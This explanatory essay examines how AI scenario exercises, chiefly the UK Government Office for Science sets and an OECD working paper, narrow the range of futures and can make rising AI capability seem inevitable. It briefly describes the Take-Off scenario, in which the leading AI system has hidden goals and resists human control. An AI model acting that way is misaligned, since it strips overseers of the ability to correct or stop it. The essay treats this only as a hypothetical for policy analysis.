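# Scenario planning for advanced AI and whether its range of futures makes one outcome seem inevitable

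## What scenarios are and how a future can come to seem inevitable

Scenario planning is a way of preparing for the future by describing several courses events could take, called scenarios, and working out what each would require. Unlike a forecast, which states how likely an event is or when to expect it, a scenario doesn't need to include a probability. Military analysts and oil companies developed the method in the mid-twentieth century, and governments and research groups now apply it to advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

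A scenario set (the group of scenarios that one exercise publishes together) has to leave out most futures, because nobody can describe them all. For example, the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) offers civil servants five futures for testing their policies. They range from one in which AI progress slows down to one in which AI outperforms human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI grows more capable in all five, and the Office's first key finding is that "AI capabilities will continue to increase". That could be a result of the analysis or an assumption the analysts started with.

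The Government Office for Science scored each of its five scenarios from 1 to 5 on six factors, one of which is capability. Even a capability score of 1 means systems "substantially more capable than those available today", so no combination of scores could have produced a future in which AI stops improving. The Office may well be right that capability will rise, and it cites measured trends, heavy investment and expert opinion. But the agreement of the five scenarios is not further evidence, because the scoring guaranteed it.

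Critics of AI scenarios charge that a narrow range of futures makes one outcome look inevitable and so favours one technological path. Scenario writers answer that their range follows the evidence. The dispute is hard to judge without knowing what scenario planning is for, and the meaning of "inevitable" shifts within it.

### From nuclear war to the oil shock

Farber and Lakhtakia (2008), in *Scenario Planning and Nanotechnological Futures*, trace scenario planning to the limits of probability as a guide to decisions and to systems analysis at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close ties to the military. RAND analysts had tried to estimate the odds of different outcomes and calculate the best expected result, but they had no record of past nuclear wars on which to base the odds. In *On Thermonuclear War*, Herman Kahn, a physicist who joined RAND in 1947, instead worked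 through how such a war might start and what would follow. He left in 1961 and founded the Hudson Institute, a think tank, to study wider social questions.

In a later book, *The Year 2000*, Kahn and Anthony Wiener defined scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events that direct attention to causes and decision points. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), a paper on generating scenarios by computer, still uses that definition. According to Kahn and Wiener, a scenario should show how a situation might come about, step by step, and what each actor could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along. Part of a scenario's purpose, in this sense, is to show where people can still change course. Some critics thought scenarios could lose touch with reality. Kahn replied, in a passage that Farber and Lakhtakia quote, that the analyst is not predicting anything, and that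 even an unrealistic scenario can help a discussion by showing that a possibility is unrealistic.

The oil company Shell made heavy use of unrealistic scenarios. According to the Harvard Business Review (2013), Pierre Wack, who had come across Kahn's work as a planner at Shell's French subsidiary, shaped the company's method with Edward Newland. Their first sets failed. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, describes four early scenarios: business as usual, a tripling of the tax that oil-producing states took, low economic growth, and a shift to coal and nuclear power. Each was consistent and together they covered a wide range, but Shell's top managers could not use them to make decisions. All four also assumed that the producing states would take more tax after 1975, when the Teheran agreement that fixed their share came up for renegotiation. This is a shared assumption, a feature that is the same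 in every scenario of a set.

Wack's team then compared each producing country's reserves with its ability to spend oil revenue usefully, and found that no country had plenty of both. Saudi Arabia could pump far more oil but had little reason to, while Indonesia needed the money but lacked the reserves. Meanwhile, demand for imported oil was rising fast. The planners concluded that a supply disruption was coming, and in September 1972 they showed Shell's management two families of scenarios.

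In the A-family scenarios, the disruption arrived in 1975, and the scenarios differed in how the world responded. In the B-family scenarios, there was enough oil, and the planners built them to show that they were implausible. One B scenario needed about ten years of low growth, just as a boom was beginning. Another, called "three miracles", needed large finds in every oil region at once, producers willing to run down their reserves for consumers' benefit, and no war or accident while the world had no spare capacity. Wack writes that the implausibility of the low-growth scenario made "the inevitability of a major disruption more plain to managers".

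By 1973 the planners had dropped the B-family. Their new set included two "phantom" scenarios for the optimists, but these only delayed the disruption by five or fifteen years, so it now happened in every scenario. The oil embargo came that October, about two years ahead of the date in the 1972 scenarios.

This episode made the method famous. Wack recounts that his team had reached a conclusion through careful analysis and used the alternative scenarios to win managers over to it. He writes of the coming price rise that "we knew it would happen". Retellings can make the exercise sound more open-minded. Abdelwahed and colleagues, for instance, describe scenarios ranging from restricted oil supply to uninterrupted growth, and they treat all the scenarios in a set as equally plausible. The Harvard Business Review says that Shell-style planning "has never really been about predicting the future",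 which is hard to reconcile with Wack's account. There is also reason for caution about the method's success, since Wack was writing about his own work twelve years later and admits that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the 1972 scenarios in the months after he presented them.

Scenario planning has had two uses from early on. Kahn's scenarios drew attention to choices, while Shell's planners looked for forces that would compel an outcome whatever anyone chose. They wanted managers to stop hoping for a different one.

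### What planners ask of a scenario

Planners commonly use scenarios to test a policy or an investment. They work out how it would fare in each scenario, then look for changes that would help it survive more of them. The Government Office for Science also recommends its scenarios for contingency plans, early warnings and challenges to orthodox thinking. Wack mainly aimed to change managers' "mental models", because managers consider only the options that fit them. McKinsey's *The use and abuse of scenarios*, a consultant's account of 25 years with the method, adds that a scenario lets junior staff question the boss's assumptions without appearing disloyal.

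Scenario planning does not strictly require probabilities. A plan that does tolerably well in every scenario is attractive even if nobody knows which one will happen. But it offers no assurance about futures outside the range considered. McKinsey cites an investment bank that in 2001 assumed a 5 per cent fall in revenue as its worst case and then faced a much deeper downturn.

Scenario studies also differ in the question behind them. Börjeson and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, sort them by what the user needs to know:

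- What will happen? These are predictive scenarios, which include forecasts and "what-if" studies of a specified event.
- What can happen? These are explorative scenarios. Some cover external developments that the user does not control, others the results of the user's own strategies.
- How can a specific target be reached? These are normative scenarios, in which the planner starts from a goal and looks for a path to it, either within present structures or by transforming them.

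Readers often mistake one kind of scenario for another. In *The field of scenarios*, Goeminne and Mutombo give the example of *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 study of population and resources, which showed where the world was heading if nothing profound changed. They argue that much of the later distrust of such work came from misunderstanding what that information was for. The UK set belongs with the explorative scenarios about external developments. It deliberately leaves out any policy intervention by the UK government, so that officials can test interventions against it. That is sensible for the purpose, but it means that all five futures show AI affecting the British state without the state acting to shape it.

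A second set of terms classifies the futures themselves. *The Futures Cone, use and history* (Voros, 2017) defines the terms most planners use, with a diagram of a cone that widens from the present. Possible futures might happen, perhaps with knowledge we do not yet have; Voros's example is warp drive. Plausible futures could happen given our current understanding of how the world works, though planners apply this test in quite different ways. Probable futures are considered likely, usually based on current trends. Each of these classes sits inside the one before it. Preferred futures are those somebody thinks ought to happen, and they can fall anywhere in the cone.

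Voros stresses that all these labels are judgements made in the present, and that they change. The Moon landing passed through most of them, from preposterous to planned, before it happened. He also describes the idea that the future is not fixed or inevitable as perhaps the founding axiom of futures studies. Practitioners do not always talk that way; McKinsey, for example, lists the discovery of "inevitable or near-inevitable futures" among the chief benefits of scenarios.

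### Three meanings of "inevitable"

People disagree partly because they use "inevitable" to mean three different things: that an outcome appears in every scenario of a set, that its probability is near one, or that nobody could prevent it.

An outcome can appear in every scenario without being very likely or unavoidable. Higher oil taxes featured in all four of Shell's early scenarios. The planners could have written the same four whether they put the odds of a tax rise at 60 per cent or 95 per cent, so a manager could not have inferred the odds from them. The rise was also still preventable, because governments and companies were due to negotiate taxes and either side could have acted differently.

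An outcome can also be nearly certain and still be preventable, as the 1973 scenarios show. Wack was almost certain that the disruption would happen, largely because of reserves and the interests of the producing states. But his confidence also rested partly on a judgement about the consuming countries, which could have cut their oil use early, as they did in one of the discarded B scenarios. After talking to these governments, Wack's team concluded that they would react only after the event. The team correctly forecast what the governments would choose to do, but this did not show that they had no choice.

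The UK scenarios support only the weakest of the three claims, since capability rises in all of them. Estimating each scenario's likelihood was outside the scope of the work, although the key finding that capability "will" increase reads like a confident forecast. The scenarios offer little evidence about whether anyone could prevent the rise. In two scenarios, progress slows after 2028 because computing power or data run short or because conflict disrupts supply chains. No government or company decides to slow it in either scenario.

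There can be a good reason to put the same thing in every scenario. Wack used the term "predetermined elements" for events that have already occurred, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, the river will rise downstream at Benares some days later, and a planner would be wrong to leave this out of one scenario for the sake of variety. On this view, a narrow range of scenarios is sometimes accurate.

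Some of the rise in AI capability is already predetermined. The Government Office for Science points out that even in a marked slowdown, firms could get more out of AI by finding new ways to build it into products and working practices. Better frontier models are less certain, because they depend on chips, data and money that developers still have to find. McKinsey's list of predetermined outcomes also includes the reversal of trends that cannot last, under the heading "Trees don't grow to the sky", and a sceptic could put the growth of AI there. The best defence of the UK scenarios is that they look only four years ahead, and a trend that cannot last for 25 years may easily last for four. Readers can check this argument about likelihood against evidence, which they cannot do with the agreement of five scenarios alone.

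McKinsey also warns that if everyone in an organisation sorts the world into the four boxes of a scenario grid, they may persuade themselves that only four kinds of outcome exist. This is a practitioner's impression with no experiment to support it, but critics of AI scenarios fear something similar.

### AI terms and the main exercises

Three terms recur in AI scenarios. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches humans at most cognitive work, though definitions differ on how capable it must be. A takeoff is a period in which AI progress speeds up sharply because AI systems do the research that improves AI. An AI model's time horizon, a measure from the testing organisation METR, is the length of task it can complete with about a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The Government Office for Science reports that the time horizon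 for software tasks rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The Office adds that this figure covers one kind of task at partial reliability and does not imply the same autonomy elsewhere.

Several exercises now describe the future of AI for a wide audience. The UK government has produced two sets of five scenarios, one in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, developed in 2023, and one in the 2026 update. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has its own set. *AI 2027*, by a small group of forecasters and writers, is a storyline scenario, one detailed sequence of dated events. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, collects probabilities and dates instead of stories. So does the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records.

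## How institutions reduce many possible AI futures to a few

The UK Government Office for Science has published how many AI futures it started with and how many were left after each round of cuts. Its procedure is a good example of how a range narrows because readers can tell what kind of future each step removed and who made the decision.

The Government Office for Science quickly built its first set of scenarios, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), and warns that it may have missed evidence or perspectives as a result. The scenarios informed the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The Office consulted over 70 experts from industry, academia and policy making for the scenarios and a companion paper on risks.

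### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

The Office first chose five critical uncertainties, meaning factors that matter a great deal to the future of AI and are hard to predict. They were how capable AI becomes, who owns it and has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and whether countries cooperate.

The choice of which factors to treat as uncertain determines how the scenarios can differ. If planners think a factor is important but certain, they give it the same value in every scenario. If they consider it minor, they may leave it out. Nobody counts the futures excluded at this step, though there are probably more of them than at any later step. Each extra factor with two possible outcomes doubles the number of combinations, so ten factors would have given 1,024.

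The Office then gave each uncertainty an axis between two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. The five uncertainties, with two outcomes each, give 32 combinations. In one, AI is highly capable, open to everyone, unsafe and little used, and countries do not cooperate. This step excluded outcomes beyond the ends of each axis and, for the time being, those in between.

The Office used general morphological analysis to cut down the 32. This technique is for problems that involve many factors and are hard to solve by calculation. The analyst lists the possible outcomes for each factor, then checks whether each pair of outcomes could hold in the same world. If a pair could not, the analyst removes every combination that contains it. The Office combined this technique with workshops and impact mapping, a graphic planning method.

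Morphological analysis is attractive because analysts can judge pairs of outcomes instead of assessing every combination separately. Five factors with two outcomes each produce 40 pairs to judge. But each judgement has a large effect. If analysts decide that two outcomes can't occur together, they remove eight of the 32 combinations, because each of the other three factors could have had either outcome.

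An analyst who makes the plausible assumption that people would never widely use unsafe AI eliminates eight futures, and with them any world in which competition pushes firms and armies to deploy systems they should not trust. The Office's own 2026 set includes such a world, with a security score of 1 out of 5 and an adoption score of 4.

The Office's tests left 13 combinations, a result that as few as four negative verdicts out of 40 could have produced. For example, if the five factors are placed in a row and every future in which two neighbours are both low is ruled out, exactly 13 combinations survive. The Office may have rejected many more pairs, but a handful of opinions can be enough to narrow the set this far. Comparing pairs also misses conflicts that arise only when three outcomes are combined. It does not show how likely a surviving combination is, or how strongly one outcome encourages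 another. A related technique called cross-impact balance analysis tries to capture the strength of those influences.

Experts then voted for the five of the 13 futures they judged most diverse and informative. The other eight had all passed the consistency tests, so the experts left them out because they found them less useful, rather than because they thought them impossible.

It is hard to vote for a diverse set of scenarios, because diversity depends on the whole set and there are 1,287 ways to pick five scenarios from 13. A vote on individual scenarios can easily pick two that resemble each other. The Office seems to have concluded that this had happened. In 2026 it merged two of the winners, Unpredictable Advanced AI and Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, because they overlapped.

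The Office also deliberately avoided any largely benign future, because the scenarios were to contain no action by the UK government and most of the experts it spoke to thought that good outcomes would need government action. As a result, none of the five finished scenarios scores above 3 on the Office's 1-to-5 scale for global cooperation, although half of the original 32 combinations had countries cooperating.

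### What the 2026 update changed

In its June 2026 update, the Government Office for Science kept broadly the same uncertainties. After peer review, it separated AI's effect on jobs from how widely people use AI, which brought the number to six. It also moved limits on computing power and data into the capability factor.

Six factors, each scored from 1 to 5, allow 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, so the five scenarios cover one in 3,125. This ratio overstates how much is left out, because many neighbouring combinations hardly differ. But the Office did not work through the combinations. It says it used the same methodology as in 2023, but it describes no new elimination round or vote. It rewrote the scenarios using fresh evidence, expert workshops and peer review, and four of the five were developed from scenarios in the earlier set.

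The scores of the two sets look like this:

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Safety or security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023: Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | – | 1 |
| 2023: AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | – | 1 |
| 2023: AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | – | 2 |
| 2023: Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | – | 2 |
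| 2023: AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | – | 3 |
| 2026: Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2026: Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2026: Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 2026: Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2026: Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are less precise than they look. Slow Burn, for instance, has an access score of 3 in the scenario and 2 in the annex that explains the changes.

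The Office now sorts all its scenarios by capability into three trajectories, in which progress slows, continues at its current rate or takes off. The other uncertainties create differences within each trajectory. Two scenarios have the lowest capability score, compared with one in 2023, which makes the new set look more cautious about AI.

A capability score of 1 now describes more advanced AI than it did in 2023. In AI Disappoints, the least capable future of 2023, AI had improved somewhat since the early 2020s but more slowly than many expected, and investors were looking for the next big development. In Slow Burn, its successor, progress slows only after 2028. By 2030 AI writes nearly all code, outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity, and matches a competent human assistant at well-defined tasks. It still struggles to produce new insights or finish open-ended work.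 The Office says it wanted to show more clearly that AI is unlikely to "conclusively disappoint".

The Office raised the floor of its scenarios partly to keep up with progress in AI. AI in 2026 could already do things that would have looked impressive in 2023, and a scenario for 2030 can't sensibly include AI less capable than today's. But the Office also built two more years of progress into its slowest future.

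The cooperation scale has a similar limit at its upper end. The top score describes a world in which countries agree on shared standards for governing AI but still compete strategically and militarise AI. So rivalry continues in all five scenarios, including Augmented Growth, which scores 5.

Less obviously, merging the two 2023 scenarios removed a comparison that showed high capability did not determine a scenario's other features. Both had the highest capability score but differed on almost everything else. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, the most capable models were open source, unsafe and not widely used. In Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, access was restricted, safety scored 4 and use was very widespread.

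In 2026 only the Take-Off scenario has the top score for capability. In it, the leading developers keep their models closed, the best system has hidden goals and resists human control, and the US and China are in an arms race. Because no other scenario scores as high, all these features look like consequences of high capability.

The Office's reason for putting them together is that safety measures tend to lag behind capability, and may lag further the faster capability improves. This is a good reason to include Take-Off, but a weaker one to leave out a future in which very capable AI turns out to be controllable. The Office acknowledges in its own evidence review that existing safety methods may prove adequate. It also concedes that highly capable AI could coexist with low adoption, as it did in Unpredictable Advanced AI, but no 2026 scenario shows this.

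The update also left the set without a scenario centred on narrow AI systems, which do one job or a small range of related jobs. AI Disrupts the Workforce was about capable systems of this kind. Its successor, Transformation Economy, has a similar plot of automation and public anger, but its AI can do most of the tasks that a remote worker could. The annex comparing the two sets mentions only that the adoption score has risen. General-purpose systems advanced a great deal between 2023 and 2026, and the Office says that its other axes take narrower systems into account. Still, the change is directly relevant to the complaint that AI scenarios favour one technological path.

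However, the Office widened its range in one respect by adding Augmented Growth, a scenario with an economic boom and largely secure systems, to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. In 2023 it had deliberately excluded such futures. The Office changed its mind about what would be useful to its readers, and did not base either decision on a consistency test.

### The OECD's four rates of progress

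Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD, took a simpler approach than combining several uncertainties. Their four scenarios differ only in how quickly AI becomes more capable. To develop them, the team reviewed research, interviewed nine specialists in computer science or robotics, and used standard foresight methods such as trend analysis and horizon scanning. An OECD expert group then reviewed the draft scenarios.

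To make the scenarios concrete, they estimated AI's time horizon for software tasks in 2030 (the length of task it completes about half the time):

- Progress Stalls: existing methods hit their limits soon after 2025, and the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. The authors compare this to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. AI can complete 4-hour tasks.
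- Progress Slows: AI keeps improving, but researchers have already made the easy gains, as they had in antibiotic discovery by the end of the 1960s. AI can complete 2-day tasks.
- Progress Continues: AI advances as much between 2025 and 2030 as it did between 2020 and 2025. The model here is the computer chip, which doubled in power about every two years for five decades. AI can complete 24-day tasks.
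- Progress Accelerates: larger models, new breakthroughs and AI's own contribution to AI research bring it level with humans on most or all cognitive abilities. DNA sequencing improved at an increasing rate in this way from 2000 to 2020. AI can complete tasks of more than a month.

AI progress has many dimensions, and the scenarios cover nine of them, from language and creativity to physical manipulation. Each is rated on an OECD scale of 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on every one. The four main scenarios assume that the abilities keep improving at about their present rates relative to one another.

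Eight variants, two for each scenario, relax that assumption:

- Under Progress Stalls, AI becomes either a narrow tool that is very good at tasks such as coding, or a simple agent that can handle routine computer work.
- Under Progress Slows, either robots do better than expected or social skills do worse.
- Under Progress Continues, AI remains forgetful or remains confined to digital work.
- Under Progress Accelerates, AI reaches human level on all nine abilities, which the authors treat as one version of AGI, or goes beyond it to superintelligence.

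The variants all alter what AI can do. None of them alters who controls it or how countries respond.

Hobbs and colleagues chose their scenarios differently from the UK analysts. They set out evidence for and against the plausibility of each scenario, and kept all four because the evidence was "insufficient to discount" any of them. For example, they cite signs that larger models are bringing smaller gains than developers expected as evidence for a stall, but they also point out that researchers have kept finding better algorithms, so at least some further improvement is likely.

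Under this rule, a scenario stays in unless someone can show that it should be excluded. The resulting scenarios range from no progress in capability to superintelligence. But because exclusion takes so much evidence, readers learn little from a scenario's inclusion. The scenarios have no probabilities attached, and because all four are described at similar length, they can seem equally likely.

The experts interviewed expected levels of AI performance in 2030 that matched the Progress Slows and Progress Continues scenarios, but all of them considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. Some thought superintelligence by 2030 was plausible, while others doubted that AI would reach human ability even over several decades.

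### A plateau in 2025 and a plateau now

The OECD paper uses evidence up to October 2025, and events have already tested its lowest scenario, Progress Stalls. That scenario's figure of 4 hours is double the length of task that AI could complete when the authors were writing, which implies a starting point of about 2 hours. By February 2026, when the OECD published the paper, the METR figure that the Government Office for Science cites had reached 12 hours.

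On this measure, AI had passed the 2030 level of Progress Stalls before most people could have read about that scenario. It was also ahead of Progress Continues, which uses the historical trend of task length doubling about every seven months. At that rate, going from 2-hour to 12-hour tasks would take about a year and a half, but it took well under a year. The February figure was still short of the 2-day tasks in Progress Slows, though that scenario had more than four years left to run.

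This evidence covers only one skill. Hobbs and colleagues made similar estimates for six other kinds of task, some with much lower starting points. In Progress Stalls, AI can still complete only tasks of about 3 minutes when it has to operate a computer visually or control a simulated robot arm. A 12-hour software task doesn't show that those abilities have improved, but it is enough to show that the scenario as a whole, with capabilities "largely unchanged" from 2025, no longer describes the best systems.

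People who said that AI would stop at its 2025 level were mistaken, at least about software, but the gains of the past year do not refute those who say in late 2026 that progress is about to stop. If they are right, AI in 2030 will be much more capable than in Progress Stalls and less capable than in Slow Burn, where rapid progress continues until 2028.

Neither exercise describes a future in which AI progress levels off now. Hobbs and colleagues come closest when they mention that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then level off, but they do not develop the idea. A planner who wants to test a policy against an immediate plateau would have to write that scenario.

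### What the sets have in common

The three sets differ in what they allow to vary:

| Feature | Government Office for Science, 2023 set | Government Office for Science, 2026 set | Hobbs and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising capability | Constant, though the pace varies | Constant, though the pace varies | Varies: flat in one scenario, rising in three |
| Concentrated development | Varies: access scores 1 or 5 | Varies: access scores run from 1 to 5 | Outside the scenarios; the authors name it as an influence on the pace of progress |
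| International competition | Nearly constant: cooperation never scores above 3 | Constant: rivalry persists even at the top cooperation score | Outside the scenarios; the authors name it as an influence on the pace of progress |
| Deliberate restraint | No UK policy, and no scenario summary mentions a chosen slowdown | No UK policy, and neither regulation nor public backlash prevents any of the five futures | One possible cause of a stall or slowdown |
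| AI other than general-purpose models | One scenario centres on narrow systems | In the background; the capability axis covers general-purpose systems only | Narrow tools and simple robots appear as variants |

Leaving a factor unspecified in a scenario is different from holding it constant. The UK scenarios of 2026 state that countries will continue to compete over AI. The OECD scenarios leave this open, so readers will probably assume whatever they already expect.

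A feature can also vary across a set of scenarios and still appear in the set's conclusions. One of the Office's key findings in 2026 is that a few large companies will probably continue to dominate frontier AI, yet in the Open Frontier scenario many companies and nations compete at the frontier. These are consistent because the Office presents its findings as themes that recur across "most or all" futures. But the finding therefore rests on evidence about the market, such as the cost of training the largest models, and readers should judge it on that evidence.

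The scenario sets give the least attention to deliberate restraint. None has a scenario about governments or companies choosing to slow AI down and what happens next. The 2026 UK set makes this an explicit assumption, but in its annex on critical uncertainties, where it is easy to miss. There the Office lists the conditions its high-adoption scenarios require. One is that regulation, major policy interventions and public backlash have not prevented the outcome, which the Office says is true of all the scenarios.

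Hobbs and colleagues write that AI progress could stall or slow because policy "deliberately or unintentionally" holds it back, or because the public grows cautious. But they sort futures by how capable AI becomes, so an international agreement to stop and a technical dead end belong to the same scenario.

A government plan that suits one cause of a plateau in AI progress could fail badly under another. If researchers have run out of ideas, nobody needs to enforce the plateau, but it could end with the next good idea. A plateau that countries have agreed to lasts only as long as they comply, and each has to worry about whether the others are cheating.

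The Office appears to have written no scenario about restraint because, in 2023, it treated slowing AI down as a possible response to the scenarios rather than as part of them. It noted that many people wanted to slow AI down so that regulators could catch up, and it listed the pace of change among the choices facing policymakers. Treating restraint as a response fits the purpose of the exercise, but it leaves officials with no description of a world in which restraint has been tried.

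### How independent the exercises are

The 2026 UK and OECD sets agree on a good deal, but the groups that produced them overlapped, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately. Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, was at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, by the time he reviewed or advised on the UK set as an outside expert. The nine experts interviewed for the OECD paper included Jonas Sandbrink of the UK AI Security Institute, which helped to produce the UK set. The OECD paper also acknowledges comments from the UK delegation, and the UK report cites the OECD paper.

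The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also connects them. It shares contributors with the OECD paper, and Bengio was another of the nine interviewees. The OECD's web page for *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* says that the paper contributed to the 2026 edition of the safety report. The UK report also cites that edition. Both sets of scenarios also rely heavily on measurements from METR and the research organisation Epoch AI.

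The three UK trajectories correspond closely to the OECD's Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates. In the middle future of both sets, AI completes work that would take a person about a month. In the most advanced, robots handle "complex tasks in dynamic real-world environments in many industries and roles", a phrase that appears in both sets. The fourth OECD scenario, Progress Stalls, has no UK counterpart and is the only one in which AI does not become more capable.

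Drawing on other institutions' work is reasonable, because few people specialise in forecasting AI and an institution that ignored that work would produce worse scenarios. By June 2026 the Office also had good reason to drop the scenario in which AI plateaus at its 2025 level, since AI had already passed that level. But a minister who receives both documents should not treat them as two independent opinions, because comparing them won't reveal a mistake they share.

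### Futures without a British policy response

Because the Government Office for Science left UK policy out of its scenarios, officials can see what a policy would add. In the Transformation Economy scenario, for instance, unemployment reaches recession levels and only half of the people who lose their jobs to AI find new work. An official can ask how much a retraining programme would help. If the scenario already included one, the official could not tell what difference it made.

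The method has a drawback, which the Office acknowledged in its first set of scenarios when it wrote that it was "implausible to imagine the UK government does nothing" before 2030 to steer towards a better future. Every scenario passed a test of plausibility, yet each assumes this inaction, which the Office itself does not believe. The assumption is reasonable in a tool for testing policy, but it makes the scenarios a poor guide to what will happen.

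A reader who misses the condition, that the UK government does nothing new, is likely to conclude wrongly that experts expect things to go badly, or that AI will cause mass unemployment or serious harm whatever the government does. The 2023 scenarios are all troubling because the Office chose troubling ones, and it said that a more positive future was possible and that the risks were not inevitable. The scenarios also offer no evidence that government action would fail. The Office's 2026 finding that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms" ends with "without government intervention", and leaving out those words makes a conditional statement look like a prediction.

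The condition also applies to only one country, so other governments still act in these scenarios. In Take-Off, the leading American companies have merged into a partnership with their government, and China has nationalised its AI sector. In Augmented Growth, allies including the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners have set international safety standards. The UK is one of the five, so this scenario includes British participation even though it is supposed to exclude British policy. Elsewhere, large powers shape AI and Britain does not, and a reader could easily conclude that only large powers can. The Office does think that a single government's influence is limited, but the scenarios cannot show how limited, because the Office excluded that influence from the start.

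The Office expects users to add policy back into the scenarios. Among other exercises, it recommends that they describe the future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. Users can also narrow the range further, as the Department of Health and Social Care did when it adapted the 2026 scenarios for its own planning. The department treated high AI capability as a baseline assumption and thought the important question was how the health and care system would use advanced AI and who would benefit. It therefore kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and dropped both scenarios in which progress slows.

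The three scenarios the department kept are the most demanding for a health service, so it has reason to concentrate on them if time is limited. But its plans can also fail because a technology arrives late or works less well than promised. If the department counts on AI to shorten waiting lists or replace staff it cannot recruit, Slow Burn is the scenario that would expose that risk.

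## How planners judge whether a future is plausible

Planners use "plausible" for at least five different properties, and a future can have some of them without the others. The UK analysts removed futures whose parts were inconsistent with each other and called the rest plausible. The OECD team kept every future it could not rule out on the evidence and called those plausible too.

Van der Helm (2006), in *Towards a clarification of probability, possibility and plausibility*, complained that people who study the future often use these three terms interchangeably. He blamed their lack of interest in clarifying their own vocabulary. Urueña (2019), in *Understanding "plausibility"*, still found no consensus on what plausibility means or how to apply it.

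The choice of definition matters a great deal for a future without close precedents, such as a verified international halt to frontier AI training. In one version, at least 20 countries, including the US and China, would sign a binding agreement before 2030 to stop training models above a certain size, and inspectors would check data centres for compliance. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, uses a similar agreement without inspectors as one of the factors in its AI scenarios.

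### One future, five tests

The least demanding definition of "plausible" is "able to happen", which Abdelwahed and colleagues use in their paper on computer-generated scenarios. A blog post from the University of Turku (2023) defines a weaker word, "possible", in almost the same way, as not contradicting what is known. The halt passes this test because governments know how to close a data centre and no known fact prevents them from agreeing to do so. A halt that every country signs next week would also pass. The test leaves planners with far more futures than they can write up.

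A second definition requires the parts of a scenario to be consistent with one another. Whether the halt passes this test depends on what else happens in the scenario. Some analysts would reject a scenario that combines a halt with intense rivalry between the US and China. Others would point out that the US and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties while they were rivals.

Analysts often rely on opinions about cause and effect when they call a combination of factors inconsistent. The Centre for Future Generations treated nine factors as yes-or-no questions, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations, then looked for pairs and triplets of answers to exclude. Each excluded pair removes 128 combinations. One of its exclusions is close to pure logic, because if an American company is at least a year ahead of every competitor, the US cannot be less than a year ahead of China.

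The Centre also dropped every future in which the US and China are already racing to build AI before it can greatly speed up AI research, because it predicted that governments would not give AI such priority without those gains. It left out futures with powerful, freely available models that nobody misuses on a large scale because it thought misuse was more relevant to policy, not because it considered those futures unlikely. The finished set does include a halt, in an ending called Unstable Pause, in which competition drives developers back to larger models.

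Under a third definition, from *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (Wiek, Keeler and colleagues, 2013), a scenario is sufficiently plausible if there is enough evidence to call it "occurrable". There is some evidence that a halt could occur, because countries already have agreements that let inspectors into nuclear sites and chemical plants. But those agreements allow civilian industry to continue, while a halt would stop AI companies from doing much of their main work.

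Planners also disagree about how much evidence is enough. The Hamburg Climate Futures Outlook of 2021, which Shell's *Are we now range bound on temperature* (2021) summarises, set a high standard. It examined whether the social forces needed for deep decarbonisation by 2050 had enough momentum, found that none did, and concluded that this future was not currently plausible. By that standard, a precedent in chemical weapons control would not make an AI halt plausible. Governments and public opinion would already have to be moving towards one. This is a reasonable way to judge where the world is heading, but it counts against any future that nobody has begun to work for.

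A fourth definition depends on the audience. *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios* (Pendleton, Pritchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a plausible future as one that decision-makers can picture, discuss with colleagues and accept as legitimate. An arms control negotiator might immediately accept the halt as plausible, while a chip company's strategist might refuse to discuss it. *Negotiating Plausibility* (Selin, 2014) describes a nanotechnology project at Arizona State University in which plausibility was itself negotiated.

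This definition can reinforce itself. Pendleton and colleagues warn that familiar futures can gain influence within an institution even when the evidence for them is weak. If officials rarely read about a halt, they will find it harder to picture, and scenario writers who want to be taken seriously may leave it out again.

Finally, some people call a future plausible if its probability is above some level. Someone who gives the halt a 3 per cent chance by 2030 would include it with a threshold of 1 per cent but not with one of 5 per cent. Adding a condition to the description, such as China's signature or on-site inspection, can lower the probability but never raise it, so a loosely described halt could pass the threshold while a more detailed one failed.

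When experts say only that a halt is implausible, readers cannot tell whether they mean that it is unprecedented or just unlikely.

### How people judge plausibility in practice

In a common form of scenario planning, planners choose two uncertain factors, give each "the two most extreme, yet still plausible" outcomes, and combine these in a four-box grid. They ask for plausible rather than probable outcomes because they expect this to make people think more broadly. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*.

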